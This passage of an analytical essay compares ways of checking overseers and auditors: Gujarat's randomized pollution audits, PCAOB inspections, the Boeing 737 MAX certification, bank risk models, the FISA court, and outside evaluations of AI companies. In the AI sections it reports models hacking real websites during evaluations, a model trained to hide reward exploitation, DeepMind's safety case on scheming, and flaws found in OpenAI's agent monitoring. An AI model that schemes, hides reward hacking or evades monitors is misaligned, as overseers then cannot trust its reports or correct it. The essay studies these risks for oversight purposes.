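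An auditor can therefore narrow both the expertise gap and the volume gap. But the overseer now depends on a second party that knows more than she does, and someone has to oversee the auditor. A report of "no problems found" looks the same whether the auditor searched for a month or didn't search at all.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has broken the rules. Let B be what the auditor loses by reporting it, such as the client's future fees. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

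pL ≥ B.

If keeping a client is worth 20,000 to an auditor and exposure for a false report would cost it 200,000, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to cancel the gain from a false report. In most audit markets the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a lot to gain from keeping the company happy. Where nobody repeats the auditor's work, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and even a severe penalty makes little difference.

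Some evidence suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands. Inspectors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the buyer did, and fewer when they had inspected the factory before.

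These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the incentives, because factories that pay for their own inspections may differ in other ways from those that don't. Measuring that effect requires assigning the incentives at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the state's Pollution Control Board, which regulates some 20,000 plants. On paper the rules were strict. Every audit team needed members with set qualifications, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report.

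But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The Board hardly ever checked the auditors' work, and it reviewed their reports mostly as a formality because it thought them too unreliable to use. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors were inventing some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the Board to test a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, took part for two years. A random 233 of them got the new system, which made four changes:

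- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not when they would happen.
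- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The lottery and the central pool removed most of B, since a plant could no longer drop an auditor who gave it a bad report. The back-checks raised p, and accuracy pay raised L. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

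Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants still under the usual system, which let them measure how much its auditors had been lying. According to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. They reported nearly three-quarters of the plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings showed a plant complying when it wasn't.

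Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the pollution readings they submitted were 50% to 70% higher. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. They did not become perfectly honest, and their readings still clustered a little below the limit.

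Six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, a cut of 28% according to Duflo and colleagues' summary. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for air. The auditors' worst recorded lies were about particulates in the air, but more honest reports did little to reduce air pollution. Water pollution was a priority for the Board, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

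The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply in other industries or countries. Gujarat's government found the results persuasive and adopted the reforms in January 2015.

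The Board's own officials needed the authority to assign and pay the auditors, the power to punish plants, and a second team that could repeat some measurements and had no clients to please. They did not need to be better chemists than the auditors. The second team also removes the need for an endless chain of overseers. Two honest teams measuring the same pipe with the same instrument should get roughly the same number, so even someone who knows nothing about effluent can tell that a large disagreement is a warning sign.

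### Inspecting the accountants

The United States faced the same problem with company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and $27 million for other services. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors and fines those who do bad work. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined. Companies still pay the firms that audit them. The reform therefore raised p and L but left much of B in place.

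PCAOB inspectors usually read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the evidence in them supports the auditor's opinion, rather than recounting the stock or phoning the customers themselves. The evidence was insufficient in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures probably make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors pick many audits for being risky, and an opinion without enough evidence behind it may still be correct. But investors who read only the auditor's opinion would not have noticed these failures.

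Whether such inspections improve audits is hard to tell because every auditor of a US-listed company is supposed to be open to them. But many foreign companies listed in the United States use auditors at home, and some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

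The comparison is between auditors that inspectors were allowed to visit and auditors they were not, regardless of whether a visit had taken place, so much of the effect may come from the threat of inspection alone. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, and countries that refused may have had worse auditing for other reasons. The additional warnings are an improvement only if they were justified, and no one repeated the audits to check.

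The threat of inspection works only if auditors can't predict which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from PCAOB employees, some of whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits' papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on its training exams.

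### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI companies also let outside evaluators examine their models, under terms that the two sides negotiate themselves. One of the main evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

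Later that year METR took on the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It worked there from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it examined the company's records more than its models.

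Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified, gradable tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but different assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

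METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that judgment very uncertain. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, or find that the idea doesn't work.

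Readers can't check much of this. According to the opening note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders have to take most of that finding on trust, though it is perhaps the assessment's most important one for anyone trying to prepare.

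METR's terms are meant to show readers how much they must take on trust. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, only free use of the company's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

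In the pilot earlier in the year, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. Readers who compare the two statements can see that they must take far more of the later assessment on trust.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Almost no one |
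| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20% of readings |
| US listed companies | The company | The company | PCAOB inspectors, by reading a sample of audit files |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR, apart from free use of models | Anyone, but only from the redacted report |

B may still be above zero even though METR has no fee to lose, because METR needs companies to give it access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Unlike a plant in Gujarat's new system, which could not have told the auditor to skip a chimney, Anthropic also controlled part of the agenda. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

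### What could replace the back-check

An overseer of AI auditors needs something like the second measurement in Gujarat, and the closest equivalent is to repeat the auditor's test. If an auditor reports that a released model refuses to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, another team can try the same requests the next day. This is less straightforward than measuring effluent, because a model may respond differently to different testers, as Transluce found. Some of the most important questions are about unreleased models or what a company does with them, and few outsiders can examine either even once.

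Repeating METR's assessment would be even harder. A second team with the same data could reasonably have arrived at 1.2 or 2.7, since METR judged that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A difference that large between two readings in Gujarat would have suggested cheating, but here it would show only that the question is difficult. If an overseer used such disagreements to reward accuracy, it would also punish honest auditors for bad luck.

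Random checks also work best when there are many items to check. An auditor who submits hundreds of readings will eventually have one back-checked, but an evaluator may carry out only a few large investigations a year, each different from the last.

An overseer could also test auditors by giving them a problem with a known answer, as the *BMJ* did when it planted errors in a paper. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this hidden. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a pass rate, but an overseer could use the same method to find out which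 auditors are competent and how much access they need. The method is a weaker test of honesty, because the auditor has no valued client to protect.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, would rather have the scientific community check evaluators' work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it saw, but not that it had made the right judgments. PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's working papers in a similar way, except that they also see the confidential ones.

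Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules, and an auditor in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit. But AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to focus for now on producing evidence, as scientists would. If that is right, back-checks will become useful only after researchers agree on what to measure.

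### The dispute over embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work within them to verify that they were doing so. At Anthropic, evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

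Even Amodei's critics see reasons to put evaluators close to the staff. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily." METR's interviews support his point. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments used to be skipped because the programming was too slow, and that with AI people now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR could not have learned either of these things from benchmark scores. Interviews require staff who feel free to talk, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October put that freedom in question.

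The objection is that auditors who work alongside the staff will come to share their views. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo imagines the auditors going to Friday drinks and finding it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that inspectors become more lenient with organizations they know. The factory inspectors in the study by Short and colleagues recorded fewer violations at factories they already knew, although some of those factories may have improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to keep examiners on site at large banks, and in 2009 it asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. People Beim interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one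 recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

Rotating evaluators regularly could help, but it would lose the familiarity that makes an embedded evaluator useful, and there may not be enough evaluators to do it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. METR assessed Anthropic with two and a half people. Evaluators also compete with AI companies for the same experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about all a small organisation can do.

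Redaction is the other main point of dispute. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not to remove findings for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a proposal that begins with a right to redact has already lost "in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

METR's assessment, published with redactions in November, was an early test. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument, since the evaluation was meant to help slow the race, and a report that helped competitors speed up would defeat that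 purpose. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers who can't see the missing parts can't tell whether a particular passage was removed mainly for safety or for commercial advantage.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion, which is some evidence that the ban on removing unfavourable findings held. It is not strong evidence, because a company may not mind a finding that it is improving its products twice as fast as before.

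The secrecy might matter less if the full report went to a government, which could receive METR's evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it. Auditors in Gujarat sent their readings to the regulator, and bank examiners' reports normally stay confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress ask for the full report and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. An official could then check what the company had removed and why, provided the government had someone able to understand the material.

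In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company can withdraw an invitation to evaluators, a weakness that a legal requirement would address but that neither METR's terms nor Anthropic's goodwill can fix. The requirement alone would not determine who chooses the evaluators or who checks them.

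### The White House deadline

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, companies promised the US government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

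On December 5 the companies still had 26 days until the deadline. Anthropic appeared to be furthest ahead. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were already working as its evaluators. Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in METR's pilot in the spring, but Nvidia and SpaceX had not. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had since spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A short exercise like this also doesn't establish who will check the systems next time.

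Meeting the deadline will be easier than making the audits informative. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits will have the same basic flaw as Gujarat's usual system unless someone else repeats part of the work. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. That excludes some obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor can meet both conditions and still want to be invited back. The six companies have a separate deadline of January 31, 2027, for minimum standards on their internal controls, so the first auditors may start work a month before those standards exist.

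## Relying on the overseen party to certify itself

In *self-certification*, the overseen party uses its own staff, models or reports to establish that it meets the rules. Overseers who fall behind often ask for this because the overseen party already has the data, the tools and the people who understand the work. An outside auditor needs someone to give it access, explain the work and hand over the data.

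It saves the overseer from repeating the work, but she still has to know how far to trust the result. Suppose 90% of an aircraft maker's designs are safe, and its engineers certify all of those plus a share q of the unsafe ones. The chance that a certified design is safe is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1q).

If the engineers let through one in ten unsafe designs, the chance that a certified design is safe is 99%. If they are under pressure and let through eight in ten, it is 92%. A regulator who reads only the certificates can't tell which kind of engineers she is dealing with. To estimate q, the share of unsafe designs they let through, she needs to check some designs another way.

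### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that the FAA authorises companies to carry out safety checks and other functions that the agency would normally handle. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 employees in the authorised unit.

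In March 2017 the FAA certified the first 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its larger engines tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

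Boeing knew things about MCAS that it did not pass on. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed not to describe MCAS as a new function outside the company, because doing so might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed with this decision.

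In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it anyway, but the FAA engineers who certified the plane and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. So part of the failure was inside the FAA, where the information did not reach the people who needed it.

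The DOT Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, in February 2021. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, as AVweb noted, but the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model. This led to what the inspector general called a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

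The FAA tried to keep the riskiest checks for itself and delegate the rest. But it relied on Boeing's description of the plane to decide which checks were risky, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. The FAA also delegated more of the certification plans to the Boeing unit as the work went on, from 28 of 87 initially to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the inspector general.

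In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of Boeing's authorised employees reported perceiving undue pressure. The inspector general concluded that the structure did not ensure their independence from the company.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a say in who joins the authorised units, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the units' work. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general was still not sure that the agency could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing. The FAA had also begun inspecting every new MAX itself before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing take over these inspections in alternate weeks, which should make it easier to compare the company's inspections with its own. The comparison can reveal badly assembled planes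 but not a dangerous design, because a plane can match its approved design perfectly and still be unsafe.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

Bank regulators let banks estimate the risk of their own loans. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Under a simple rule that requires the same capital for loans to safe and risky companies, banks have a reason to prefer the risky ones, which pay more interest. The international rules known as Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, allowed banks to estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models. A formula then converted the estimate into a capital requirement.

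For a typical €100 million company loan, a bank that estimates a 2% chance of default must hold about €9.2 million of capital, while one that estimates 1% must hold about €7.4 million. Halving the estimate lets a bank make the same loan with a fifth less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model used to make these estimates, but they couldn't check everything that went into it. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated in 2012 that a large bank needed more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital requirement.

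German banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved their models, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the old rule. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They compared the default probabilities that banks reported with the defaults that followed.

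Banks reported lower default probabilities for loans already under their models than for loans still waiting for approval to move under them, but the loans under the models defaulted more often. The estimates for those loans were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and banks with more to gain from low estimates understated the risk more.

The 2008 financial crisis would have made even honest forecasts wrong, but it affected both sets of loans, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Supervisors and banks did not choose at random which portfolios would move to the new system first, so other explanations remain possible. However, banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their models implied and makes an innocent mistake less likely.

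A supervisor would have had to wait years for the defaults, but she could see the interest rates from the start. Even if she couldn't follow the model, she could have asked why a bank charged more for loans it called safer. The bank set those rates to make money, not to satisfy her, so they were harder to distort.

In 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, agreed on a cruder safeguard. A bank's models may not reduce its total risk measure below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method requires €8 billion of capital, the models can lower that only to about €5.8 billion. Supervisors can apply this floor without knowing whether a model is right, but it also penalises banks whose loans really are as safe as their models estimate.

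### A court that depends on the agency's account

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises the National Security Agency to collect communications and sets conditions on their use. For most of the court's history, its judges heard almost entirely from the government, in secret. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". He said other courts are in the same position when they enforce orders against the government. But in an ordinary case, the people affected usually know enough to complain.

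From May 2006, the court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Analysts could search the records only for phone numbers and other identifiers they had reason to link to terrorism. The NSA also compared new records with an "alert list" every day, and the government assured the court that every identifier on it met the same standard. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court this was wrong. Of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, only 1,935 had been through the required check.

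The NSA explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. If so, the court could have received a false assurance without anyone lying. The officials who signed it may have known little more than Judge Walton about what the software did. Walton stopped relying on the agency's word and for several months required it to get the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies.

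In October 2011, another judge on the court, John Bates, found that the government had also misdescribed its collection of internet traffic, the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years. This time, after questions from the court, NSA staff had read a random sample of 50,440 intercepted items. Bates concluded from the results that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He still relied on the NSA to count honestly, but a court can question a sample with a stated method more easily than a general assurance.

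The government reported these problems itself, so self-certification did eventually work, although it took more than two and a half years for the phone records. The judges can't estimate how many violations they never heard about. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. These lawyers can challenge the government's legal reasoning, but they mostly depend on the same agency for the facts.

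### Why regulators delegate anyway

The MAX and the surveillance court are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often delegation fails. Suppose regulators delegate 1,000 approvals and handle 100 themselves, and two of the delegated approvals and one of the others end in disaster. Delegated approvals then account for two of the three disasters, even though they failed only a fifth as often. The German study is better evidence because it covers ordinary loans and not only the banks that collapsed.

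Aviation has a much better record than the MAX suggests. The inspector general began the 2021 report by acknowledging the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and the agency had been delegating certification work for decades. In the nine years before the first MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a large US airline. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve credit, and nobody knows how the FAA would have done without delegation. But a system that routinely approved dangerous aircraft could hardly have produced this record.

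Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that replacing the manufacturers' staff would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Elwell had a reason to make the alternative look expensive, but even half that number would mean recruiting thousands of engineers whom the manufacturers also want. The recruits would also know less about a particular aircraft than the people who designed it.

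### What Anthropic told the public

No US agency has to approve a new AI model before its release, so AI companies largely certify themselves, often against rules they wrote. In 2025, Anthropic piloted a risk report that assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. It asked METR to review the report as a trial of "a potential future accountability process" (Anthropic, 2025). The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It removes some text from the public version to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. An internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and Anthropic asks them whether the redactions are appropriate.

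A report can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

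Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covered events up to July 15. It also covered an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic had revised since February. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

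In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic was more candid in the private version, which Brinsa also quotes, and gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

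METR read the private version during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

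The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic may have sincerely believed that the figure was below 2. But an early warning is meant to tell people when a danger has become plausible, and the public version gave them only the company's best guess. METR could discover the difference between the versions because it had both, while readers of the public version could not.

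On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who was not speaking for METR and had not seen its unredacted assessment, had already concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had met the threshold.

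METR had much less information when it reviewed another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps and contradictions in its argument, but not facts that the company left out or never noticed.

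Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, so Mowshowitz doubts the company's assurance that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

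The same report is also evidence for self-reporting. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An outsider would have had little chance of finding this. Mowshowitz criticises much of the report, but it moderately improved his opinion of the company because it revealed so much that Anthropic could have kept quiet.

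### DeepMind's assumption about human oversight

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A team of six outsiders reviewed the argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's findings.

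DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. To cause such harm under similar oversight, a scheming AI system would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans. It would also need *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is operating. In DeepMind's tests, the model did not show enough of either.

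The requirement for exceptional stealth depends on the claim that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. Barrett and colleagues found almost no support for this claim. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the published case offered only a short paragraph asserting the claim, without a formal threat model, worked examples or case studies. The reviewers called the paragraph an intuitive analogy.

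They also found counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything, but a single change got through the ordinary controls and caused large losses. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

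The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's losses fell short of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues set that financial threshold themselves because DeepMind's safety case had not defined the term. The claim was about human employees in general, so one clear exception refutes it, even though neither accident happened at Google, where the controls may be better.

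Even if the claim were true of people, it might not apply to AI systems. They work faster and at a larger scale than employees, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they may produce more than anyone can review. Human reviewers also get tired, come to trust automated systems too much, and learn to ignore frequent alerts. DeepMind did not say what the oversight would consist of or who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

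Barrett and colleagues viewed DeepMind's tests of the model more favorably. They judged them moderately good evidence that the model couldn't match the stealth of top humans on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it couldn't do so in real use. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, in which case their standard may have been too strict.

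DeepMind and Boeing both relied on an assumption about how people would respond when the technology failed. Boeing had simulator evidence against its assumption but did not pass it on, and the two crashes revealed the error. DeepMind published its assumption as a separate step in an argument, so six people working part-time could see that it lacked evidence. But they could not tell from the published case whether Google's staff would catch a scheming model.

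## Supervising through a chain of intermediate overseers

The president of a large manufacturer never sees most of the work she is responsible for. She supervises a few vice-presidents, who supervise plant managers, and so on down to a foreman who can tell whether a technician has fitted a valve properly. Each person only has to understand and watch the level directly below.

Nested oversight would use this idea to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. People would only need to be good enough to supervise the first system in the chain, even if nobody could judge the work of the last. But managers are usually at least as competent as the people they manage, whereas in nested oversight every overseer is weaker than the system it oversees.

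### Losing control across layers

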